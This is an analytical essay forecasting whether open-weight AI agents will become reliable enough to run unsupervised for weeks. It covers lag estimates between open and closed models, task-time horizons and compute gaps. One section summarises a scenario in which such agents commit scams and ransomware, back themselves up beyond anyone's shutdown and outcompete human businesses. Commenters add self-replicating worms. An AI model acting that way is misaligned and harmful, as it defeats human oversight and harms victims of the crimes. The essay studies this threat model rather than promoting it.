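# How likely is a widely available open-weight AI agent that works reliably on long tasks within a few years?

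## What exactly is being forecast?

An open-weight AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on a computer over many steps, with each step chosen by a language model that anyone can download. Such agents already exist, but it is uncertain whether, within a few years, they will become reliable enough to work for days or weeks without supervision, and perhaps to earn what it costs to run them. No company or government could then switch all of them off, because the copies would be on machines with many different owners. Forecasts of this outcome are hard to compare unless forecasters agree on the agent, tasks and date they mean.

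A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, and the weights determine how the model responds to any input. *Beyond the binary*, a paper from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defines an open-weight model as one whose weights are public, so that other people can reuse, modify or adapt it. Many people call such models open-source, although their developers often don't release the training data and code. A closed model stays on its developer's machines. Customers send it requests, and the developer can watch for misuse, close an account or withdraw the model. Nobody can control an open-weight model in these ways once other people have copies.

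The frontier is the set of most capable models publicly available at a given date, and closed models have led it for several years. The lag is the number of months between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the lag at about three months in early December 2026, when Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight ones.

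A model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, a memory and a loop to work in. The scaffold passes the model an instruction and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished or the budget runs out. The programmer Simon Willison calls one common type a "terminal agent", a command-line tool that can read and write files and run commands for its user. As the tutorial *Own your AI agent* points out, a commercial AI service is a model plus retrieval, tools, memory and a good deal of engineering, so it shouldn't be compared with a bare open-weight model in a chat window. A fair comparison between open and closed models uses the same scaffold for both.

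The phrase "open-source agent" can therefore refer to an agent whose scaffold alone is public or to one whose model is public too. Google and OpenAI both publish the code of their terminal agents, as Willison notes, while the models those agents call are closed. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, became popular in early 2026. According to Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026), users typically run it on their own computers, but it relies on bigger models such as ChatGPT. Anyone can copy OpenClaw, but a copy connected to a closed model stops working when the model's developer closes the account. In February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark asked in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), what would happen to people's ability to control such agents once open-weight models became good enough to support them. The forecast concerns that later stage, when both the scaffold and the model are public.

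### The 35% estimate

*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a post that was on the forum LessWrong by August 2026, gives one probability for such a future. It calls the future it describes quite plausible in the next few years, with a "~35% chance that something vaguely like this occurs", perhaps within a year. In the imagined scenario, an "open-source LLM agent" has full access to the internet and to tools, and is instructed to make as much money as possible. On average, it covers its compute costs and makes a modest profit.

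The author does not think this is far off. The post puts the required ability slightly above that of the best closed models then publicly available, with "long-horizon reliability and goal-setting being the only thing missing". Long-horizon reliability means a high and repeatable success rate on tasks that would take a person many hours or days. Goal-setting means turning a purpose supplied by a person, which in the post is making money, into workable subgoals, keeping to them, and dropping those that fail.

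The rest of the post describes the consequences the author expects. If the agent's returns beat the market by enough to make up for the added risk, people will start huge numbers of copies, and the by-products of the agents' money-making schemes will flood the internet. The author expects scams and ransomware, since agents without legal or ethical limits may earn more. Even where profits are tiny, states and terrorist groups gain a deniable tool that pays for itself. The author sees no way to undo any of this, because the agents can back themselves up anywhere with enough computing power to run them. That is only possible if the agents have their own weights, so "open-source" here has to mean an open-weight model, not just an open scaffold. The author predicts that groups of agents will then begin to coordinate and compete, and that some will grow into fully automated businesses that outcompete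 human ones.

In the comments, some readers predicted natural selection among self-copying agents, or computer worms that use AI to break into machines, while others doubted that the agents could stay profitable once many of them were competing. The author's 35% doesn't cover any of these predictions. One commenter made a more usable forecast, that the first self-replicating worm driven by a language model would appear by July 2027. It has a date and an observable event, though no probability. The post's 35% is harder to check because "the next few years" is not a date and people could disagree afterwards about whether "something vaguely like this" had happened. For example, if criminals flooded the internet with agents that ran on stolen accounts for closed models, readers would disagree about whether that counted.

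The 35% also covers the whole scenario, with the flood of agents included, and this affects how it bears on the narrower question of whether the agent will exist at all. If the scenario requires the agent, the two probabilities are related as follows:

P(scenario) = P(agent exists) × P(the rest follows, given that the agent exists)

The second factor cannot exceed 1, so the probability that the agent exists must be at least 35%. How much higher it should be depends on how likely a flood is once the agent exists. Someone who accepts the post's 35% should put the agent's existence at about 39% if they think a flood would then have a 90% chance, and at 70% if they think it would have a 50% chance. Anyone who puts that chance below 35% cannot accept the post's number, because the agent's probability would have to exceed 100%.

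This 35% floor applies only to the kind of agent the author had in mind. If we define the agent as more capable than the scenario needs, the probability might well be lower. The floor also weakens to the extent that "vaguely like this" includes futures without an open-weight agent, such as the one with the stolen accounts.

### Four conditions

To be checkable, the claim must require a single model to meet four conditions. Its weights must be public and its abilities near the frontier. It must work reliably on long tasks. It must manage its own subgoals well enough to turn a broad instruction into a useful result. And many independent parties must hold and run copies that no one can recall (proliferation). If one model passes the reliability test but only a weaker one spreads, the claim is not met.

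The post uses "near the frontier" to mean a fixed level of ability, slightly above the best public closed models of mid-2026, rather than a fixed distance behind the leaders. Open-weight models have since passed that level in general ability. Raschka compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, and by Raschka's dating no public closed model had scored that high before September 1, 2026, by which time the post had been published. If the author was right about what was missing, the forecast now depends only on reliability and goal-setting.

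A dispute over a much better-known forecast shows why distance might matter too. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how AI might develop over the following years, centring on leading laboratories and their governments. Andrew Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, objected that this and similar scenarios leave out open models or treat them as a side issue. By Dickson's count, *AI 2027* uses the term "open source" once, in passing. Dickson argued that models with a given dangerous ability reach the public about a year after the laboratories have them (the lag at the time), and that a system that alarms its developers one year should still be part of the story the next.

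One of the scenario's authors, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, defended the omission in the replies, saying that space was short and that once AI systems are speeding up AI research, a year's delay makes a model irrelevant because far stronger systems are by then at work in the economy, the military and law enforcement. Dickson replied that many AI researchers would not find this obvious and asked for evidence. The disagreement is over whether to judge an agent by its absolute ability or by how far it lags behind the frontier. Absolute ability is what matters for sending phishing emails, but the lag matters more for earning money in competition with closed agents or getting past defenders who use them. Since the agent in the post has to cover its own costs, a checkable question should include a limit on the lag, although the case for one is weaker where the concern is harm rather than profit.

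Some scenarios avoid the gap that Dickson describes. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* treats open-weight models as something that spreads power and also calls for stronger defences, and *Agentic mess a failure story* features many open-source agents working for small and medium-sized businesses. But the most widely read scenario offers little help with this question, so a forecaster has to build the probability from estimates of its parts.

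### A strict and a loose version

The table below turns the conditions into two questions with the same deadline. Other people could reasonably choose different thresholds.

| Condition | Strict version | Loose version |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model near the frontier | Lag of six months or less on the day the weights come out | Lag of twelve months or less |
| Reliability on long tasks | 80% success on tasks worth 40 human hours | 50% success on tasks worth 8 human hours |
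| Workable goal-setting | A 30-day run from a one-line instruction, without help, with income that covers all costs on average | A 30-day run from a plan that a person writes and may correct weekly, with income that covers compute costs on average |
| Proliferation | At least 1,000 independent operators | At least 10 independent operators |
| Deadline | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |

A six-month limit on the lag looks easy to meet, but a three-month limit looks much harder. Raschka lists five prominent open-weight releases since 2024, with lags at launch of 64, 71, 95, 130 and 175 days. All five fall within six months, but only two fall within three. The result also depends on the day of measurement, because the lag grows until a successor is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind a month later, so it would have passed a three-month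 test at release and narrowly failed it in December. These figures measure the lag behind public closed models. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, as Raschka notes, so the lag behind unreleased models could be longer.

The reliability thresholds use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert a working day. The loose threshold is low by this measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) gave the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours as early as March 2026, with a 95% confidence interval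 from 5.3 to 66 hours. If open-weight agents trail closed ones on long tasks by no more than they do on general tests, the loose reliability condition may already be met, and the loose question then depends on whether the agent is worth what it costs to run.

Raising the task length from 8 to 40 hours adds somewhere between nine months and a year and a half to the forecast. The increase is fivefold, or about 2.3 doublings. Horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, by Cotra's account, and every four months according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This estimate assumes that each doubling is about equally hard, which is not true everywhere on the scale. The statistician William Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI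 systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so early progress through that range was relatively easy. Outside that range, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same amount of difficulty, so progress from 8 to 40 hours should not be easier in the same way.

The success rate matters because long jobs come in sequences. Suppose a month's work consists of five 40-hour tasks, each dependent on the one before, and the agent cannot recover from a failure. At 80% success per task, it completes all five about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). At 50%, it does so about 3% of the time. Real agents can retry, and real projects are seldom such strict chains, but an agent that fails half the time needs either a supervisor or work in which failures matter little. Mass scams are work of that kind, so a reliability threshold modelled on professional software projects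 could exclude an agent that is already good enough for crime.

The choice of tasks may shift the answer more than either number. METR's tasks come mainly from software, where a program can often check the result. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on real work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By that ratio, a 40-hour horizon on the benchmark corresponds to roughly an hour of everyday research work. Closing that gap would take about five more doublings, or at least 20 months at the faster pace, and Naam reports that the gap is growing. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents complete 46%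 of research tasks that last two to four hours, far short of 80% at 40 hours. Two forecasters could both follow the evidence and still give very different probabilities for the strict version if one means benchmark tasks and the other means ordinary paid work.

It may also be hard to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times barely change under different assumptions about how long people take on each task, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours might therefore mean a true horizon of anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. METR's researchers acknowledge a wider measurement problem in their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds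 that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

For goal-setting, the two versions differ mainly in who makes the plan. In the loose version, a person decides what the agent will sell and can rescue it once a week. In the strict version, the agent has to find the opportunity, notice when it has chosen badly and change course. Present models look weakest at this kind of work. METR's update found them worse at tasks that need judgment than at coding, Newsroom America reports. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. This may be partly because developers train models by rewarding success, which works well when a program can check the answer at once and badly when success is vague or slow to appear. Profit is a mixed case because a bank balance is easy to read but may take weeks to show whether a plan was any good.

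The post requires a profit "on average", so every run started has to count, including those that lose money. Without that rule, one lucky run among a thousand failures would meet the condition. An average can still mislead, because a single large ransom payment could cover the losses of many useless runs. In the strict version, "all costs" includes account fees, tools and advertising as well as compute. Both versions count illegal income, because the post predicted that much of the money would come from crime. Criminals rarely disclose their earnings, so a success of that sort might go unrecorded for some time.

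Any prominent open-weight release meets the loose threshold for proliferation, ten unrelated users, almost at once. A thousand operators is harder to reach, because people must have a reason to keep the agent running and be able to pay for the hardware. Even that falls well short of the flood described in the post. The threshold is based on operators rather than copies because a court could order one company to stop running a million copies, even if their output could fill the internet, but no single order would reach a thousand operators in many countries, even if they ran fewer copies in total.

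The deadline sets the end of "the next few years" at a little over three years after December 2026. Moving it a year earlier, to the end of 2028, would remove three doublings at the four-month pace. That reduces the task length reached by a factor of eight, which is more than the fivefold difference between 8 and 40 hours. At the slower historical pace, the reduction is a factor of just under four. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore make quite different forecasts if one takes "a few years" to mean two and the other five.

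## How far behind the frontier are open-weight models?

Estimates published in 2026 put the lag at anywhere from a few weeks to ten months, and evaluators can disagree by several months about a single model. The strict version of the question allows a lag of six months, so its answer can depend on which estimate is used. All the methods compare an open-weight model's test results with earlier results from closed models, but they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

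### Epoch AI's capability index

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score per model. Few models have taken all the same tests, and some tests are much harder than others, so a simple average would be misleading. The newsletter post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes how the index accounts for these differences. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty (the ability a model needs to score 50%) and slope (how sharply scores rise with ability). It then gives each model the ability score that best predicts its results on the tests it took.

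Epoch AI turns these scores into a lag by drawing two lines on a graph of ability against time, one for the best closed model so far and one for the best open-weight model. The horizontal distance between the lines is the lag in months, and the vertical distance is the gap in points. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and that the gap had averaged 7 points. The lag has varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B temporarily closed the gap by matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

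In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. This time, for each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date, and the four-month figure is the average of these daily lags.

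The estimated lag depends on how Epoch AI defines "significantly better". Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model from November 2025. It would still count as having caught up if it beat Gemini 3 Pro in at least one recalculation out of twenty. When Epoch AI required an open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew from four months to six.

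The 8-point gap does not depend on this rule, so it offers a rough check. According to scaling01's trend lines, OpenAI's scores were rising by 14.3 points a year and Anthropic's by 25. At those rates, 8 points would take four to seven months to gain, which fits the strict figure at least as well as the lenient one.

The increase in Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, from three months to four, is weak evidence that open-weight models fell further behind. Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and four months is well within the first estimate's confidence interval.

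### CAISI's ability scores

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), found a longer lag when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026. CAISI borrowed its method from the statistics of school exams, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

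p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit a large table of right and wrong answers. On this scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI assumes that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability on every task, an assumption Epoch AI does not make in its index.

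The formula makes it easy to compare two models. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e raised to the power θ − δ. If we divide one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty cancels out and only the difference in ability remains. CAISI then stretches the scale so that every 200 points triples the odds. GPT-5.5, the strongest closed model in the comparison, scored 1260, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800:

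3^((1260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 12 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the true multiple could plausibly be from 10 to 16. The gap in success rates depends on the task. The formula gives GPT-5.5 a 58% chance on tasks where DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, and a 99% chance where it succeeds 90% of the time. Few users would notice the second difference on a single task, but it would add up over a long chain of them.

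To express the gap in months, CAISI looked for the earlier American model with a similar score. This was GPT-5, released about eight months before DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own report gave a very different picture, with its model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. Some of CAISI's results show where the disagreement comes from:

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
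|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

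The two models are close on the first four tests and far apart on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's poor results on those three did not influence the choice. But CAISI's weighting gives them a lot of influence. Each of five fields counts equally, so hacking and abstract puzzles make up two-fifths of the total. Someone who wants an agent to do bookkeeping might reasonably give those two fields less weight.

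Odds calculated from the table give smaller multiples than 12. On the hacking challenges, for example, GPT-5.5's odds of success are only about five times DeepSeek V4 Pro's. This is partly because a benchmark mixes tasks of very different difficulty, and even a large advantage in odds barely changes the average score on tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail. The multiple of 12 also summarises all the fields together, and the models are much closer in some than in others.

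CAISI's next general estimate of the lag was about six months, down from eight. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, a closed model. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A two-month difference between CAISI reports is weak evidence that the gap has narrowed, because similar models can receive lags that far apart. GLM-5.2 scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro on several of the tests in the later results, including PortBench (42% against 44%) and GPQA Diamond (91% against 90%). Those results also leave out the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had been far behind.

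### Timing each threshold

A simpler approach avoids ability scores. In *How far behind are open models?* (2026), Håvard Tveit Ihle, who runs a private benchmark called WeirdML, and colleagues set score thresholds on each benchmark they studied, usually every five percentage points. They then measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on September 12, 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones on January 20, 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

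The study used 17 benchmarks and about 110 such measurements. Open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and had grown since. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so the matching trends suggest that the growth was real, though the study does not call this proof.

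This method tends to give longer lags than measuring only how far a new model is from the leader. Suppose closed models reach 30% on a test in January, 35% in March and 40% in May, and an open-weight model scores 40% in July. It matches a closed model that is two months old. But if no open-weight model had reached 30% before, the method records a lag for each of the three scores, and these lags of six, four and two months average four months. When a reader asked how Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one of the measurements, the authors replied that the model was closer to the frontier than that, but its release had ended a gap of about ten months, which the study had to count.

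Benchmarks also rarely cover every important model. If the first model to cross a threshold was never tested, the measured lag starts or ends too late. The authors therefore discarded measurements that a missing model would probably have changed a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the authors overruled some of them, each time to keep a measurement it had rejected. They published their reasons with the data, so others can check the choices.

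The study's data did not include CAISI's results, and some people distrust comparisons that use them. A commenter on the study pointed out that CAISI's scores on ARC-AGI-2 differ from the official ones. CAISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 63%, against about 69% officially, and GPT-5.5 79%, against 85%. One of the study's authors agreed that the settings were too different to compare CAISI's figures with the official scores. CAISI itself notes that it averages the tasks differently from the benchmark's makers. This is a good reason not to mix the two sets of scores, but it weakens CAISI's own estimate less. CAISI's figures for both closed models are about six points lower than the official ones, so if its procedure lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by a similar amount, the gap between the models would hardly change.

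In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) raise a broader objection that it is a mistake to measure models from all years with a single set of benchmarks. This applies to Epoch AI as well as CAISI. Each benchmark distinguishes well between the models of its own time, but developers then improve on it until nearly all of them score close to the maximum. Statistical scales partly answer this objection because they account for difficulty and can link models that took different tests. But they still assume that one number can describe both a model built to answer questions in 2023 and an agent built to run commands in 2026. That assumption seems harder to defend the further apart the models are.

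### Why the answers differ

The biggest cause is probably that developers train towards public tests. Ihle and colleagues used the same method for both kinds of benchmark and found a lag nearly twice as long on private ones as on public ones. They suspect that developers of open-weight models leave some benchmark questions in their training data, tune their models to do well on the tests, or both. Epoch AI says its own four-month estimate may be too low for a similar reason. If this is right, the private-benchmark figure is the better guide to how a model will do on work its developer did not anticipate. Ihle and colleagues speculate that the lag on real work is longer still, because the large closed laboratories have more business customers and learn from how those customers use their models.

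The result of one unusual test fits this suspicion. In September 2026, open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Few developers are likely to have trained for this skill directly.

Private tests also have faults, however, and some of these favour closed models, which would make the lag look longer than it is. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and has access to most of its problems. To test a closed model on ARC-AGI-2, the evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's own service, where they could leak into later training. Only six of the paper's 17 benchmarks, three public and three private, had scores from a single independent evaluator who had tested every model in a comparable way. The difference between public and private tests is large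 enough that these faults are unlikely to explain all of it, but "8 to 10 months" sounds more precise than the data allow.

Faulty hosting can also make an open-weight model look worse than it is. Many companies run copies of the same public weights, and a small error in their software can make the answers worse without causing a visible failure. Evaluators often send private questions to these companies because they promise not to keep the data, whereas a Chinese developer might keep it. Hosting errors could therefore explain some of the extra lag on private tests. They don't explain the eight-month lag that CAISI found, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to make sure the setup worked.

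CAISI limited how much text a model could read and write on each task. Agents could use a million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half that on SWE-Bench Verified. (Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and the weighting counts output more heavily than input.) A token limit holds back models that need many steps, even if each step is cheap. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. A spending limit might therefore have suited it better, and spending matters more than token use for an agent that has to cover its own costs.

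Smaller choices in how a model is tested also affect its scores. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower when CAISI left out a short instruction from Z.ai about how to format the answers. That drop is as large as many of the differences between leading models.

Estimates of the lag leave out unreleased closed models, which makes it look too short. They can also make it look too long if evaluators are slow to test new open-weight models. Epoch AI warned of such delays in October 2025, when it did not yet have enough results to score several recent open-weight releases.

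Some evaluators, such as CAISI, estimate the gap between open and closed models by comparing China's best models with America's. For now this makes little difference, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese. When Ihle and colleagues repeated their analysis with only Chinese models, the results since July 2024 were almost the same. American open-weight models are further behind. By Raschka's count, the best one in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, matched the level closed models had reached 177 days earlier, a lag nearly twice that of the leading Chinese model.

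### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

All the estimates so far are backward-looking. They measure how long ago a closed model could first do what an open-weight model can do now. A forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model, and this is the figure forecasters need. If a closed agent becomes reliable on 40-hour tasks in 2028, for example, they need to know how many months later an open-weight agent will do the same.

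The forward-looking and backward-looking lags are equal if open and closed models improve steadily at the same rate. If closed models speed up or make a sudden jump, the forward-looking lag is longer, and nobody can measure it until open-weight models have caught up. scaling01 calculated both lags after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Early benchmark results gave K3 a preliminary ECI of about 155.5, between the scores of two closed models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old. Trend lines fitted to Chinese and American models gave a backward-looking lag of about six months.

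To estimate the forward-looking lag, scaling01 used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to a limited group in April 2026. Its estimated score was 161. On the Chinese trend, models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview came out, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. Moonshot's own trend pointed to late December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. The forward-looking lag was therefore roughly twice the backward-looking one when measured between neighbouring models.

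Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an early test of this forecast. It scored above Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as able as Mythos Preview, on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Raschka uses. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 2026, about seven months after Mythos Preview. If the ECI gives a similar result, open-weight models caught up well ahead of the general Chinese trend and slightly ahead of Moonshot's own. But the ECI was less favourable to Kimi K3 than the Artificial Analysis index was, so scaling01's forecast may still prove right on the ECI, the scale it was made for.

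Cloutier and colleagues also measure forwards, and they are more optimistic about open-weight models. They divide the history of language models into three eras and time how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. That time roughly halved with each era. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, in which Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5.

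Three eras are very little evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which closed model the lag is measured from. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and an open-weight model needed six months to pass it. The o1-preview figure also depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek-R1 had caught up with o1-preview after 4.3 months on some of the thresholds Ihle and colleagues used, but catching up on Cloutier and colleagues' tests took an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 and almost twice as long.

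### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Evaluators disagreed about Kimi K3 more than about any other model discussed here. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5, one of the best closed models then available, on the tests chosen by Cloutier and colleagues, which would mean it had no lag. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking, scaling01 put its lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months. Raschka found a lag of 95 days on the same firm's Progress Index when the weights came out. The preliminary ECI implied a lag of four to five months.

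This order makes sense given what the tests contain. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 was strong at both. The ECI also draws on FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a closed model seven months older. The benchmarks in Moonshot's own announcement were similarly selective. Of the 35 listed, 24 tested vision or agent work, and none tested long documents or advanced mathematics. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Despite their own test results, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, which they attributed partly to Anthropic's better software around the model but largely to the limits of benchmarks.

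The clearest independent result for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, is on hacking, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it was six to seven months behind the frontier. Official testing of the Kimi models has also focused on hacking. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 by CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, covers only cyber ability. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newer Kimi model performed about as well as a closed model from June.

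Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own service on October 23, 2026, and released the weights twelve days later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3, so the improvement must have come from something other than size. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gave it 55 on the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Artificial Analysis expected the release of the weights to cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

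Six weeks later, the gap on that index was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Stronger closed models released in November account for some of the change. But Kimi K3.1 Pro's own score had also fallen, from 55 to about 46 or 47, and new rivals cannot cause that. Artificial Analysis had probably changed the tests in the index, as it does from one version to the next. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, which is why Raschka used the Progress Index instead.

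On that steadier scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on December 3, 2026. Raschka's lag of 93 days does not directly show how long open-weight developers will need to close that gap.

These results make it likely, though not certain, that the best open-weight model of late 2026 meets the six-month limit in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at release. If its lag is about 1.8 times longer on private tests, the ratio Ihle and colleagues found, it would have been nearly four months behind, still two months within the limit. This adjustment is rough because the ratio comes from older models and a different method. Ergo, at 175 days behind, passes narrowly without the adjustment but would be more than ten months behind with it. DeepSeek V4 Pro fails the six-month limit by CAISI's measure and GLM-5.2 is borderline, but all of these models meet the twelve-month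 limit in the loose version. A forecaster who adopts the strict version should therefore name the index in advance, preferably one with private questions.

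## Will near-frontier models keep being released with open weights?

In December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one. That lag could grow if developers of open-weight models lack chips or training data, or if they keep pace but stop publishing their weights. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the outcome depends heavily on what the Chinese and US governments do.

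### Computing power

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals, which should lengthen the lag. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to estimate that it has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. They attribute Huawei's weaker chips to US export controls.

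In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity as equivalent to 81,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a common unit. According to Epoch AI, the world's largest AI data centre had about that much capacity in August 2024. By this comparison, China is two years behind in hardware, though only months behind in models.

The hardware gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, about 1.7 times its size in August 2026. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that pace, it would grow almost sixfold over the same 18 months, and Horinger would then have about 2% of its capacity. Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic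 supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

A single site can give a misleading picture of a country, however. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, about 43% of the 56 gigawatts in the United States. That gap is much smaller than the one between Horinger and Colossus 2. But these figures measure electrical power, and Huawei's chips do less computing per watt than Nvidia's.

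Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, gives several reasons in the newsletter Interconnects why Chinese developers have done so well with so few resources. Catching up costs less than inventing a new approach. Chinese companies had fewer customers to serve, which left more of their chips free for training. They also improved their methods. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. The advantage of having few customers is already shrinking, because demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions.

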